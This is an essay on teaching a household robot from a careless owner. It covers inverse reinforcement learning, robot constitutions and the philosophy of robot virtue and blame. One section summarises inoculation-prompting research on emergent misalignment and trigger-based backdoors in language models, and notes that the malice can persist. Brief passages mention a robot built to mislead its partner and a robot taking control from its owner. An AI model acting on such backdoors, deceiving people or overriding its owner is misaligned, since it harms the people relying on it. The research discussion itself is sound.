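A teacher who takes over from a pupil risks being drawn into the pupil's mistake. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured this with language models. The researchers had a teacher model continue 85 wrong attempts by a student model from various points, on problems the teacher could usually solve. As the teacher was given more of the wrong attempt, the share of its continuations that ended correctly fell from 82% to 29%. When the researchers asked the teacher to list the errors instead, the share of listed errors that were real stayed about the same however much of the attempt it had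 read. They didn't measure how many errors it missed. If people are at all similar, an owner may do better to tell the robot what it got wrong than to finish the job for it.

All of this concerns how closely the robot matches its teacher. Both formulas include the teacher's own cost on the right-hand side, and practice does not reduce it. A robot that copied the careless owner perfectly would have an extra cost of zero and would still leave the cupboard open five evenings a week.

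### Guessing what the owner wants

Engineers can also try to have the robot learn its teacher's goals. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes what someone does and works out which goals would explain that behaviour. The robot then pursues those goals in its own way, perhaps more successfully than the person it watched.

The program needs some assumption about how people get from goals to actions. It usually assumes that people choose the better option more often than the worse one, and that their errors are random. This works badly for people with a persistent weakness. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Because she smokes too often for random error to explain it, the program infers that she wants to smoke.

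Their alternative is to build the weakness into the model of the person. People tend to give too much weight to whatever is immediate, and a common way to describe this is hyperbolic discounting. In a simple version,

value now = reward / (1 + delay in days)

Suppose that one evening the owner can either rest, which is worth 4 to her immediately, or lock the cupboard, which is worth 10 but only benefits her three days later, when a child visits. Ten days before that evening, she values resting at 4/11 = 0.36 and locking the cupboard at 10/14 = 0.71, so she plans to lock it. On the evening itself, she values resting at 4 and locking the cupboard at 10/4 = 2.5, so she rests. The two values are equal one day before the evening, so she sincerely plans to lock the cupboard until then.

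If a robot doesn't account for this weakness and assumes that she always picks what is worth most to her, it will conclude that safety is worth less than 4. It may still lock the cupboard, since it doesn't get tired and she can rest while it does the job. But it will give the job too little weight when it has to choose between locking the cupboard and another task, such as finishing the laundry before its battery runs out.

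A robot that does have the model can work out more. When she rests on the evening itself, the robot learns only that a quarter of the value of safety is less than 4, so safety could be worth anything up to 16. If she also put "lock the cupboard" in her calendar ten days earlier, safety must have been worth more than 5.1, or she wouldn't have planned it. So she cares about safety more than rest, even though she rested. The robot needs the calendar entry to conclude this, because the evenings alone fit equally well with her not caring about safety.

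Evans and colleagues tested this idea with simulated people who walk around a small map looking for lunch. In one example, a man ends up at a doughnut shop on two days and at a vegetarian café on a third. On one of the doughnut days he was heading for the café but passed the shop on the way. On the café day he took a longer route that avoided the shop. The program estimated a 0.59 probability that he prefers the café, while a version that didn't allow for weakness for temptation inferred that he prefers doughnuts. The researchers showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54% of them chose the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this is not a clear majority, but it suggests that people don't simply assume someone wants what he chooses most often.

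The owner might also fail to lock up because she forgets or wrongly believes she has already done it. The program in the lunch experiments could allow for false beliefs as well as temptation, and in many cases several explanations fitted equally well.

More data doesn't always solve this. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that when people discount hyperbolically, their behaviour generally contains too little information to identify the best course of action, even if the program models their discounting correctly.

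They also point out a more philosophical difficulty. A person's preferences can depend on when she is asked. In their example, buying a gym membership has a value of −1, exercising −16 and the benefits 30, with one step of delay between each. The person divides a value by 2 if it is one step away and by 3 if it is two steps away. Beforehand, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she buys the membership. Once she has it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. Her preferences therefore can't settle whether a program meant to help her should get her to the gym or let her go home.

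*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests that correcting such inconsistencies may be a proper job for an adviser. That seems right for the cupboard, where the person at risk is a child who never agreed to anything. It is less clearly right for the gym, where a robot that always sided with the person who made the plan would be exhausting to live with.

### Why behaviour alone can't separate goals from faults

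Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general limit. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into actions and includes all her faults. A robot sees only the actions. Even if it could predict her actions perfectly in every situation, it couldn't work out both parts, because for any set of goals there is some planner that would produce the same actions.

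At least four explanations fit the owner's behaviour perfectly:

- She wants the pills locked away, but gets tired and careless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, including leaving the cupboard open five evenings out of seven, and has no faults at all.
- She wants nothing, and acts as she does for no reason.
- She wants the pills within reach of children, and is bad at getting what she wants in precisely the way that makes her look like a careless person who wants them locked away.

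The last one is absurd, but no observation of her behaviour can rule it out. If a planner p turns the goals R into her actions, then a planner that does the opposite of what p would do turns the opposite goals into the same actions. The two reversals cancel, as the minus signs do when two negative numbers are multiplied.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual scientific remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the explanation that the owner is malicious is about as simple as the one that she is careless, since it needs only two extra minus signs. The explanations on which she has no faults, or no goals, are probably simpler than the true one, because they don't need to describe when and how she gets careless. Armstrong and Mindermann argue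 only informally that the true explanation is more complicated, but they prove the rest for any reasonable programming language.

The practical danger is that a robot might pursue the wrong goals very competently. If the robot knows nothing about how its teacher's goals lead to her actions, then whatever it does, it will do at least half as badly as it possibly could on some goals she might have.

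People guess one another's goals all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions that didn't come from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. A designer could give some of them to the robot. For example, it could assume that what people say calmly and in advance is a better sign of what they want than what they do when they're tired, or that someone who regrets an act didn't really want to do it.

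The obvious way to get more evidence is to ask the owner what she wants, and in her case it would work. But her answer is also behaviour, so it helps only if the robot assumes that she usually means what she says. This assumption is much weaker than assuming that everything she does serves her goals, and most people would readily accept it.

Looking at how someone makes a decision could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confident behaviour that his cards are better. Either way she calls. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code and see whether it calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This would be much harder with a human brain, where nobody has labelled the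 parts.

A robot that guesses correctly creates another problem. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a robot that knows an irrational person's goals may serve them best by taking control away from her. The cupboard robot might refuse to open the door when its owner has a headache at midnight, because it has calculated that she'll forget to close it. Most owners would prefer to take the risk. Even a robot that knew her goals perfectly wouldn't help her father, because serving those goals would mean keeping his painkillers from him too.

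### Ranked examples and chosen exemplars

If people can judge behaviour better than they can produce it, a designer can ask them to compare examples. In 2019 Daniel Brown and colleagues had a program learn from demonstrations that were all mediocre but came with a ranking from worst to best. The program learns to give each demonstration a score, so that

probability that A ranks above B = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

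fits the ranking as well as possible. It then looks for behaviour with an even higher score than anything it has seen. In video games and simulated robot movement, the result was often more than twice as good as the best demonstration.

Suppose the owner locks the cupboard an hour after dinner on one evening, half an hour after on another and ten minutes after on a third, and ranks the quickest evening best. The robot could learn that sooner is better and lock the cupboard as soon as dinner ends, which she has never done. But the ranking doesn't show how soon is too soon, so the robot could also lock it while she is still reaching for her pills.

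*Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) lists ranked demonstrations among the established ways for a robot to outperform a mediocre demonstrator, but uses a more cautious method. It uses the demonstrator's retries to learn which parts of a demonstration went wrong, and gives those parts less weight when the robot copies. If the demonstrator drops a key and picks it up again, the robot can learn from the demonstration without learning to drop the key.

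A designer might instead pick better teachers for the robot. Nicolas Berberich and Klaus Diepold, in *The Virtuous Machine* (2018), propose that machines learn good behaviour by imitating moral exemplars, people whose conduct is worth copying. *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (2018) makes a similar proposal, and notes that some philosophers compare becoming virtuous to becoming an excellent pianist or tennis player. Neither paper reports a trial in people's homes.

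Exemplars would help with carelessness. If a nurse forgets to lock the cupboard one evening in fifty, a robot that copies her most common action will lock it every time. But choosing the exemplar takes moral judgement, just as choosing whom to survey does. Exemplars also rarely show how to recover from a lapse, as in the case of the peg. And a nurse who rightly locks up every painkiller on a hospital ward would be a bad model for a robot in a house where an old man needs his at three in the morning.

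### Written rules

Designers can also write down what the robot should do. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). Their robot constitutions are lists of rules in ordinary language that engineers put at the start of the instructions to the robot's model. The model then checks each proposed action against the rules.

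Writing rules by hand for every danger in a home would take too long, so the researchers had models generate most of them. They started with ordinary pictures from homes and offices. One model suggested a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and another edited the picture. The first model then proposed good and bad instructions for the new scene, together with rules against the bad ones. In one example, the instruction was to leave a kitchen unattended with the stove on, and the model correctly found that this broke a rule about fire hazards and suggested turning off the stove first.

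To test the constitutions, the researchers built a set of questions called the ASIMOV benchmark, partly from these pictures and partly from hospital reports of injuries. They compared the models' answers with people's judgements about which actions were undesirable. The best constitution reached 84.3% agreement, higher than with no constitution or one written by people. Automatic revision also helped, raising agreement for one generated constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%.

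This still leaves disagreement in about one case in six, which is a lot for a machine that handles medicine. The tested models are now well over a year old, and newer ones may do better. The score also measures only whether a model recognises a bad instruction, not whether a robot avoids bad behaviour all day in a real house.

Sermanet and colleagues found that a long, prescriptive constitution holds up better if someone has tampered with the underlying model, while a very short one relies more on the model already tending to behave well. But a detailed rule can be wrong for a particular household. "Keep all medicine locked up" protects the child but harms the grandfather who needs to get to his. The broader rule "keep people safe" covers both of them and leaves the robot to work out how. The researchers don't recommend one constitution for everyone, and think people should adapt the rules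 to local laws and customs.

A written rule is an excellent remedy for the owner's own fault, as long as her later conduct can't overwrite it. She could write it on a good day, and it would stay the same when she was tired.

### Labelling bad examples as bad

All of these methods try to keep bad examples away from the robot or outweigh them with something better. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) instead leave the bad examples in and add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour. They remove the instruction when they use the model.

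In their simplest experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. A model normally picks up both habits from such training. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the trained model answered in English, but still often in capitals.

Another experiment is closer to the owner's mixture of good and bad evenings. Half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the researchers added the instruction only to the Spanish ones. The model then answered reliably in French. If this worked on a household robot, the owner could mark her careless evenings as careless, and the robot would learn its habits from the others.

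Tan and colleagues also used the method against emergent misalignment, the effect that Betley's team found with insecure code. They added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, and the general bad behaviour became much rarer in all three cases they tried. They argue that training changes a model less when the instruction already accounts for what the examples contain. This would also explain why insecure code did less damage in the earlier experiment where the user said it was for a security class.

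The instruction has to describe the bad behaviour. A similar sentence that left out the fault had no such effect. In one test, though, the researchers didn't need to know which examples were bad. They mixed 6,000 examples of insecure code that contained a secret trigger with 6,000 examples of secure code, and added to the examples an instruction saying that the assistant was evil only when the request contained something unusual. The trigger then had little effect on the finished model. An owner who can't remember which evenings she forgot might still be able to describe what those evenings had in common.

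But the method hides a habit more than it removes it. The models trained on insecure code kept writing it, because the instruction had targeted only the wider malice. Even after training, an instruction such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out that malice, and the researchers say they can't fully explain why. By analogy, a robot might lock the cupboard for months and then leave it open because someone mentioned that the household was being careless that night. These experiments were with text, though, so the results may not carry over to a robot's movements.

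Labelling could deal with the owner's lapses, but not with her treatment of her father, which she would never label as bad.

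## Whether a robot can be virtuous or blameworthy itself

If a robot learns to lock the medicine cupboard every evening, its owner can rely on it, but we can still ask whether it is good in the sense in which people call each other good. If the training fails and a child swallows the pills, we can ask whether the robot deserves any of the blame. To answer either question, we need to know what goodness and blame require besides behaviour.

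### Three ways to lock a cupboard

Aristotle compares virtue to grammar. Someone can write a correct sentence by luck, or because a friend told him what to write, and neither makes him a grammarian. In the same way, people can do the right thing without acting virtuously. To act virtuously, Aristotle thinks, a person must meet three conditions:

1. She knows what she is doing.
2. She chooses the act, and chooses it for its own sake.
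3. She acts from a firm and settled character.

A nurse, the owner and the robot might each lock a medicine cupboard on the same evening. The nurse sees the open door, thinks of the child staying the night and locks it, with no wish to do anything else. The owner sees the door from her armchair and argues with herself for ten minutes before getting up to lock it. The robot locks it because it estimates that the owner does so 93% of the time, which is more than half.

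Only the nurse clearly meets all three conditions. The owner knows what she is doing and chooses it, but she has to overcome a wish to stay in her chair, and on another evening she might fail to. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle reports the common view that a "continent" person sticks to what she has worked out she should do, while an "incontinent" person abandons it. The owner is continent on the evenings when she gets up and incontinent, or weak-willed, when she does not.

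The nurse ranks above the owner because the owner's effort shows that part of her still wants to leave the cupboard open. This may seem unfair, since the owner did something harder, but a parent choosing a babysitter would have good reason to pick the nurse.

Weakness of will is puzzling because the owner thinks she should lock the cupboard and nothing prevents her, yet she doesn't do it. Aristotle answers that people can have knowledge without using it. The owner knows that pills should be out of children's reach, but when she badly wants to rest, she fails to apply this to the door in front of her. Kraut (2022), in *Supplement to Aristotle's Ethics*, explains that what she loses at such moments was knowledge only in a loose sense. Aristotle compares it to the words of actors, sleepers and drunks, who can say something true without being guided by it.

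Only some of the owner's lapses fit this description. If she forgets about the cupboard altogether, she is careless rather than weak-willed, because no desire has pushed her knowledge aside. If she is weak-willed, she may still improve. Aristotle thought that people who become weak through habit are easier to cure than those who are weak by nature, though he warned that even a habit is hard to change.

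A robot could show something very much like weakness of will. Suppose it contains a language model, but its habits come from a separate program that averages what its owner does in the evenings. The model always says that the cupboard should be locked, yet the robot leaves it open every night. Aristotle's comparison of weak-willed people to actors fits the model's answer rather well. But the robot fails because its engineers never connected the two programs, so it needs new software, whereas the owner has a desire that pulls her away from her judgement and needs practice or help.

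The robot does not fully meet the three conditions. Its averaging program registers that the door is open, but nothing in it represents why that matters. It has no ulterior motive, unlike a man who locks the cupboard to impress his mother-in-law, but that doesn't give it a good reason for what it does. The same program would leave the door open if the owner's evenings had gone differently.

The robot's disposition isn't firm either, since about twelve mostly careless evenings can undo ninety good ones. If the maker fixed the rule permanently, the robot would be firmer than any nurse, but so would a timed lock on a cupboard, which isn't virtuous. Aristotle also meant virtue to describe a person's whole character, so someone who is scrupulous about cupboards but cruel to her father isn't virtuous.

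### The case against robot virtue

Many philosophers accept that a robot could behave as a virtuous person would, but deny that this could make it virtuous. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* makes this argument about self-driving cars. ("Phronesis" is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for.) We might learn nothing about why a machine acts by observing what it does. A virtuous person sees a child near an open cupboard as a reason to act, and such reasons have become part of who she is. A machine infers patterns of behaviour from data, so according to this paper it lacks the kind of experience it would need to act for the right reasons.

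The argument that a robot can't act for reasons because it has no conscious experience is hard to defend. The nurse might be thinking about her train home as she locks the cupboard, and she'd still be locking it because of the child. So a reason can guide someone who isn't conscious of it at the time. Critics can reply that it became her reason through years of conscious concern, which the robot never had. That may be true, but it doesn't prove that conscious concern is the only way to acquire a reason.

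The critics also argue that robots lack practical wisdom, and this argument doesn't depend on consciousness. A wise person would balance the child's safety against the father's need for his painkillers, and nobody can write a list of rules that covers every case like this. The argument was stronger when engineers had to write all the rules themselves. Language models now respond sensibly to many situations that nobody wrote a rule for, though the answers from the models that Sermanet's team tested still differed from people's in some of them.

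Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, found very little evidence that robots had achieved any kind of morality. Alan Winfield and colleagues had built a robot that stopped other robots, which stood in for people, from rolling into a hole. When two of them headed for the hole at once, it sometimes dithered between them. Susan and Michael Anderson had programmed a small humanoid robot to decide whether to remind a patient to take medicine, and whether to report a patient who refused. Sharkey thinks people should describe the first robot as safety engineering and the second as a patient reminder system. Calling such machines "ethical" may lead people to credit them with an understanding they lack, and to forget that whoever deployed them is responsible for the results.

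In a later experiment that supports her caution, Winfield and Dieter Vanderelst programmed a robot to warn a partner that was heading for the wrong target. They then made one version that raced the partner to the target and another that sent the partner the wrong way. They concluded that making a robot unethical is just as easy as making it ethical. It would be much harder to turn the nurse into someone who left pills out for children.

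Sharkey's deeper worry is that robots lack the biology that morality depends on. She draws on the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces morality in mammals to the chemistry of attachment. Mammals feel pain when they or their young are in danger and pleasure when they are safe, and more complicated social feelings grow out of these. A robot has no living body and feels no pain, so it can't care about itself, let alone about a child. The philosopher Jesse Prinz doubts that morality requires empathy but agrees that it requires emotions.

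This is a plausible account of how people came to care about one another, but it doesn't rule out that something else could come to care in another way. Sharkey accepts that she can't prove robots will never care, and says that people's views on the matter come down to belief. Her survey dates from 2017, and robots no longer need a separate program for every moral problem, so her complaint that they work only in narrow settings is somewhat weaker now. But handling more situations doesn't make a robot feel anything, so her objection about caring is as strong as it was then.

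### A kind of virtue made for robots

In *Clockwork Courage*, Okamoto (2023) argues that robots can be virtuous, but that their virtues have a different purpose from the one Aristotle gave human virtues. Aristotle held that people need virtues to live well themselves. A hammer that drives nails well is an excellent hammer, but nobody would call it ethically excellent. If a robot is only a tool, its excellence seems to be the same kind.

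A robot that is more than a tool also raises a difficulty, because a virtuous robot appears to be either impossible or a slave. Okamoto takes an example from Ryan Tonkens, who imagines a robot clown that is kind to its audience, generous to its colleagues and able to invent new tricks. If the clown is independent enough to be virtuous, it seems wrong to build it without letting it resign. But a circus would have no reason to order a robot clown that could resign.

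Okamoto argues that robots can have "virtual virtues", which serve the well-being of the people the robot affects and don't require the robot to have a happy life of its own. The cupboard robot would have such a virtue if it reliably protected the child and looked after the father too. *Virtues for AI* similarly proposes "artificial virtues", arguing that AI systems' structures and capacities are too unlike ours for the traditional list of virtues to apply unchanged.

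Okamoto gives one reason to think robot virtue is more than a new name for safety. It would be unreasonable to design a separate trait for every complicated social situation, so engineers would have to aim for a single general disposition to act well. Aristotle similarly thought that someone who really has one virtue has them all. The experiments with insecure code give this idea some support, since training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made it worse in many unrelated ways. If bad traits can spread like that, perhaps good ones can too, and training for general decency might then be more effective than training for specific situations.

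Okamoto also points out that people often accept behaviour from a person that they wouldn't accept from a robot. They will sympathise with a tired owner who leaves the cupboard open once, but will probably return a robot that does the same.

The word "virtue" still overstates what Okamoto describes. A buyer who hears that a robot is virtuous may assume that it would notice a danger nobody had prepared it for, because a virtuous person would. A designer can adopt Okamoto's goal without advertising the robot as virtuous.

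### What blame requires

Causing harm isn't enough to make someone blameworthy. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises how psychologists think people judge responsibility and blame. To decide whether someone is responsible, people consider whether she caused the harm, could control what happened, and foresaw it or should have. To decide whether she deserves blame, they also consider excuses and justifications. Suppose the owner had left the cupboard open because she heard her father fall downstairs. She would be responsible for leaving it open, but few people would blame her.

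Philosophers usually add that a blameworthy agent must be sensitive to moral reasons. We don't blame a two-year-old for leaving a cupboard open, even deliberately, because he can't yet understand why it matters. Christian List combines these ideas into three conditions. The agent must be able to judge what it ought to do and respond correctly to that judgement. It must also be able to get the information the judgement depends on, and to control which option it takes. List thinks companies can meet these conditions, for example through an ethics committee, and sees no reason in principle why an AI system couldn't.

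The cupboard robot has control in a modest sense, because nothing held its arm back and it would have locked the door if its estimate had been higher. If a remote operator had been steering it, as 1X employees sometimes do with NEO, the operator would have had control. But the robot couldn't decide to stop learning from a careless teacher, or to give more weight to her good months. People don't choose how their own memories work either, so this limit doesn't settle whether the robot can be blamed.

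Knowledge is a bigger problem. The averaging program stores one number, which contains no information about children or poison, so it couldn't have foreseen the accident and there's no point in saying that it should have. A robot with a modern language model is a harder case, because it would almost certainly give a correct warning if someone asked it what might happen when a child finds a box of pills. Whether this counts as foresight depends on whether the information affects what the robot does in the evening.

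An engineer can test whether a robot is sensitive to moral reasons by changing the reasons and seeing whether its behaviour changes. She could tell the robot that a child is coming to stay. The averaging robot would carry on as before. A robot that uses a language model to plan its actions might well lock the cupboard, and if it did so across many such tests, it would be responding to something that matters morally. But a model can also respond to the name of a wrong without detecting the wrong itself, as the chatbots did when Azeem's team asked about the shower room. People have such blind spots too, and philosophers don't agree on how many an agent can have and still be blameworthy.

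A simple robot is blameless, but philosophers disagree about more capable ones. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) divides philosophers into an accommodating camp, who think a sufficiently complex system could be a moral agent, and a sceptical camp, who think today's systems lack something moral agency requires, such as consciousness or the ability to act for reasons.

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) takes the sceptical side, arguing that models built like today's chatbots turn inputs into probable outputs, and have neither commitments nor thoughts that are really about anything. People can judge such an output right or wrong, but that doesn't make the system responsible for it. The contrast in the title is weaker than the point about commitment, because a model hardly samples at all at a temperature near 0, and nobody would say that lowering the temperature made it responsible. When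 the owner decides that the cupboard must stay locked, she makes a commitment that she can later keep or betray, and she may feel ashamed if she betrays it. When a model outputs "the cupboard must stay locked", it's unclear that it has promised anything.

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte argue that some AI systems can be blameworthy because their behaviour shows the quality of their will. A person's quality of will is roughly how much they care about what matters. A man who steps on your foot to get a better view of the stage shows that he cares too little about you, but he wouldn't show this if he did it by accident. Altehenger and colleagues rely on Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, who explain good and ill will in terms of what a person desires. Schroeder has argued that to desire something is, roughly, to have a learning system that treats it as a reward. If he is right, a robot trained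 with rewards might have desires in the relevant sense.

This depends heavily on Schroeder's theory. Someone who thinks desires must involve feelings will say that the robot has no desires, and so no will to assess. Caring too little about a child is also different from being unable to care at all. The dispute is about whether the robot is more like a man who ignores a drowning child, who has a bad will, or a lifebelt that nobody throws, which has no bad will because it can't care.

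Altehenger and colleagues also limit their claim to one kind of responsibility. The philosopher David Shoemaker distinguishes three kinds. An act is attributable to someone if it expresses her character. She is answerable for it if it reflects her judgement about what was worth doing, and accountable for it if it reflects how much regard she has for other people. Daniel Tigard has suggested that a machine could be responsible in one of these ways without the others. The cupboard robot's neglect is a stable tendency of that robot, so the neglect might be attributable to it in a thin sense. But the robot never judged that an open door was acceptable, and it never had any regard for the child to begin with.

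### Gogoshin's lower standard

All these conditions may be stricter than the ones people use. Gogoshin (2021) argues in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* that people ordinarily require much less than philosophers do before they blame or praise someone, and that some robots could meet this lower standard.

Gogoshin starts from the philosopher P. F. Strawson's view that to be responsible is to be a suitable target for reactions such as resentment and gratitude. Gogoshin then points out that people who react in these ways cannot see another person's motives. They rarely ask why someone behaved well, so a man who helps his neighbour only to impress onlookers gets the same thanks as one who wants to help. They do ask why someone behaved badly, but the answer is often an explanation that the wrongdoer made up afterwards.

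Blame also works partly as conditioning. In Gogoshin's example, a man promises to help a friend move house but stays in a bar to watch the end of a match. The friend resents him, which is unpleasant, so he is less likely to do it again. But the friend's resentment isn't what made it wrong to break the promise. The man may learn only to avoid resentment, and those around him will be satisfied as long as he turns up next time. Gogoshin concludes that blame and praise respond to one ability, following moral norms reliably, and encourage little beyond it. On this view, a robot with this ability would be morally responsible and belong to the moral community.

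One weakness of the argument is that it infers what people care about from what they can see. Just as a doctor sees a fever and treats the infection, people see behaviour and blame the motive they think is behind it, which is why they withdraw the blame when they find out they were wrong. If the friend learned that the man had missed the move because he was in hospital, the friend would stop resenting him, although the behaviour was the same. Gogoshin accepts that people value good motives and consider them when deciding on punishment, but maintains that everyday reactions can't track them well. That's true, but people can still be reacting to motives even if they often misjudge them.

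Gogoshin's standard also has the odd result that the robot in the cupboard case would become less blameworthy as its behaviour got worse. The standard applies to robots that can reliably follow norms, and Gogoshin thinks that even adults who constantly break norms lack this ability. After ninety good evenings the robot had the ability, so it would have been responsible for a single slip. Once it had learned to leave the door open every night, it had arguably lost the ability and was no longer responsible.

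Babushkina (2020), in *Robots to Blame?*, argues that blaming a robot is both irrational and morally wrong. Gogoshin takes up her point that a robot can't feel guilt or receive forgiveness, and concedes that blaming one could leave the injured person unsatisfied and make the robot a scapegoat. But some people, such as those with severe addictions, also can't give their victims the response they want. Gogoshin suggests that institutions should make amends on behalf of such people, and that similar institutions could do so for robots. Gogoshin also distinguishes between being responsible and being useful to blame, so a robot might be responsible even if nobody had any reason to blame it.

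Altehenger and Menges (2023), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, go further and argue that blaming AI systems can serve many of the same purposes as blaming people. This seems right for some purposes. If the child's parents say angrily that the robot did something terrible, they make clear to everyone in the house that the cupboard matters. If the robot learns from criticism, it may lock the door in future. But shouting at a dog can have the same benefits, so these benefits don't prove that the target deserves blame. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, also warns that makers can more easily avoid responsibility when everyone treats their product as a moral agent.

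### What people do when a robot wrongs them

If actual practices set the standard, it matters what people do. In 2012 Peter Kahn and colleagues reported an experiment in which 40 students each spent about fifteen minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled without the students' knowledge. At the end they played a game for a $20 prize. Robovie wrongly told them that they had not done well enough to win, and they lost the money. The researchers then interviewed each student for about fifty minutes.

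Sixty-five percent of the students held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. On average, they held it less accountable than they would have held a person, but more accountable than a vending machine. With only 40 participants, the margin of error on the 65% is about 15 percentage points. Robovie had also talked with the students before it cheated them, and they might have been more lenient with a less sociable robot.

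This result is a problem for both sides, because people neither treat robots as mere machines, as a strict sceptic might expect, nor hold them to the same standard as humans. The students also didn't know that an operator was speaking. Had they known, many would presumably have blamed him instead, which suggests that they cared about what produced the behaviour.

In 2025 Bertram Malle, the psychologist who proposed that robots could learn norms as children do, and several colleagues published thirteen studies with more than 7,000 participants in total. Participants read about a person or a robot who had to decide whether to sacrifice one life to save several. They had broadly similar views about what the person and the robot ought to do. But when the decision was to do nothing and let the larger group die, participants blamed the robot more than the person. One explanation is that they made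 allowances for the person because they could imagine how hard it would be to kill someone, but the researchers found only mixed evidence for this.

These were invented emergencies on a screen, which are very different from a lapse at bedtime. If the explanation is right, though, it could also apply to the cupboard case. People know what it's like to be too tired to get up, so they may blame the owner less than the robot that learned from her. Under the usual conditions for blame, she would be more blameworthy, because she understood the danger and the simple robot didn't.

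### Whether a bad upbringing excuses a robot

A robot that learned carelessness from its owner may not be excused by that training, since people also learn from careless teachers and we still blame them. If the owner's own parents kept their pills on the kitchen table, for example, nobody would accept that as an excuse for what happened to the child. Gogoshin uses a version of this argument, saying that people "program" one another through praise and blame, but only weakly, because they can still change course. A sufficiently complex robot might be weakly programmed in the same way.

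The philosopher Susan Wolf described a person whose upbringing does seem to excuse him. JoJo, the favourite son of a cruel dictator, spends his childhood at his father's side, admires him and grows up to share his values. As an adult he has people imprisoned or killed on a whim. Nobody forces him, and on reflection he sincerely wants to be this kind of man. Wolf doubts that he is responsible, because his childhood left him unable to see that what he does is wrong.

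On Wolf's view, a bad upbringing excuses someone only if it destroys the ability to tell right from wrong. The owner's childhood didn't do that. She knows the cupboard should be locked, so she is still to blame. The averaging robot is closer to JoJo, but it never had the ability he lost. A robot that could recognise the danger and change its behaviour accordingly would be closer to the owner, so its training would be a poor excuse.

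David Faraci and David Shoemaker asked people about JoJo and reported in 2010 that the answers didn't support Wolf's reaction to the case. There is also a reasonable worry that Wolf's view might excuse far too many people. She compares JoJo to slave owners and Nazis whose societies encouraged them in their beliefs. Many of them had heard the case against what they were doing, and some people around them rejected those beliefs, as JoJo might have rejected his.

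Gogoshin relies on another, earlier argument of Wolf's, that someone too kind to be cruel still deserves praise for her kindness. So an agent can be morally responsible even if something determined how she would act. But Wolf thought this was true only of good acts, and that it would be unfair to blame someone who couldn't have avoided doing wrong. Gogoshin needs robots to be able to earn both praise and blame, but Wolf's view would let a well-trained robot earn praise without making a badly trained one blameworthy.

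In 2019, Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued that even a robot with every ability that moral agency requires wouldn't be responsible for what it does, because its engineers gave it its values. They used a theory by the philosopher Alfred Mele, who imagines brainwashers replacing a woman's values overnight with the same values that her colleague developed over many years. The two women now think and act alike. In Mele's view, only the colleague is responsible for acting on those values, because the brainwashers bypassed the other woman's ability to judge what they were giving her. Hakli and Mäkelä think that a robot is in the same position as the brainwashed woman.

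So they disagree with Wolf about a robot that can question its own values. On her view, that ability could be enough to make it responsible. They think it isn't enough, because the robot would be judging its values by standards that its engineers had also installed. But children don't choose their first standards either. A four-year-old can't evaluate what her parents teach her about honesty, and she will later use it to evaluate everything else.

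Raising a child is still different from installing values. Parents have limited control over what a child comes to believe, and she can argue with them, meet other families and change her mind over many years. An engineer can set a value directly and prevent the robot from ever revising it. However, the cupboard robot's carelessness doesn't fit the story about brainwashing very well. Its engineers chose how it would learn, but nobody intended it to leave the door open, and the owner would have been horrified. The robot is in this respect more like a child who picks up a bad habit at home.

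A girl who grows up with pills on the kitchen table may later hear about a poisoning at school, question her parents' habit and decide to do things differently. The averaging robot can't do this, however long it lives with the family. If a later model could notice that its owner had become careless, ask her about it and keep locking the cupboard when she admitted that she was just tired, the comparison with people would be fair. Learning bad behaviour from its owner would then excuse the robot no more than learning it from parents excuses a person.

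## Whether punishing a robot makes sense

Suppose the parents of the child who swallowed the pills demand that somebody punish the robot. They might want to teach it to lock the cupboard, have a court condemn it, or just kick it down the stairs. People call all of these punishment, but a robot may respond well to correction even if putting it on trial would be absurd.

### Penalties, punishment and anger

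A training penalty requires only arithmetic. Imagine a version of the cupboard robot that learns from its owner's reactions instead of averaging her evenings. It gives each action a value and takes the action with the highest one. At the moment it values leaving the cupboard open at 0.4 and locking it at 0.1, so it leaves the cupboard open. The owner scolds it, which the robot's software records as −1. A common learning rule then moves the old value part of the way towards the new signal:

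new value = old value + learning rate × (signal − old value)

With a learning rate of 0.5, this gives

0.4 + 0.5 × (−1 − 0.4) = −0.3

Leaving the cupboard open now has a lower value than locking it, so the robot locks it the next evening. A second scolding for the same thing would lower the value of leaving it open to −0.65. The robot can learn this without suffering, feeling guilty or knowing what a cupboard is for.

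Punishment in the full sense requires much more. In 1959 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart listed five elements of the standard case:

1. It involves pain or something else that people normally consider unpleasant.
2. It is for an offence against legal rules.
3. It falls on an actual or supposed offender, for that offence.
4. People other than the offender administer it intentionally.
5. The authority behind it belongs to the legal system whose rules the offender broke.

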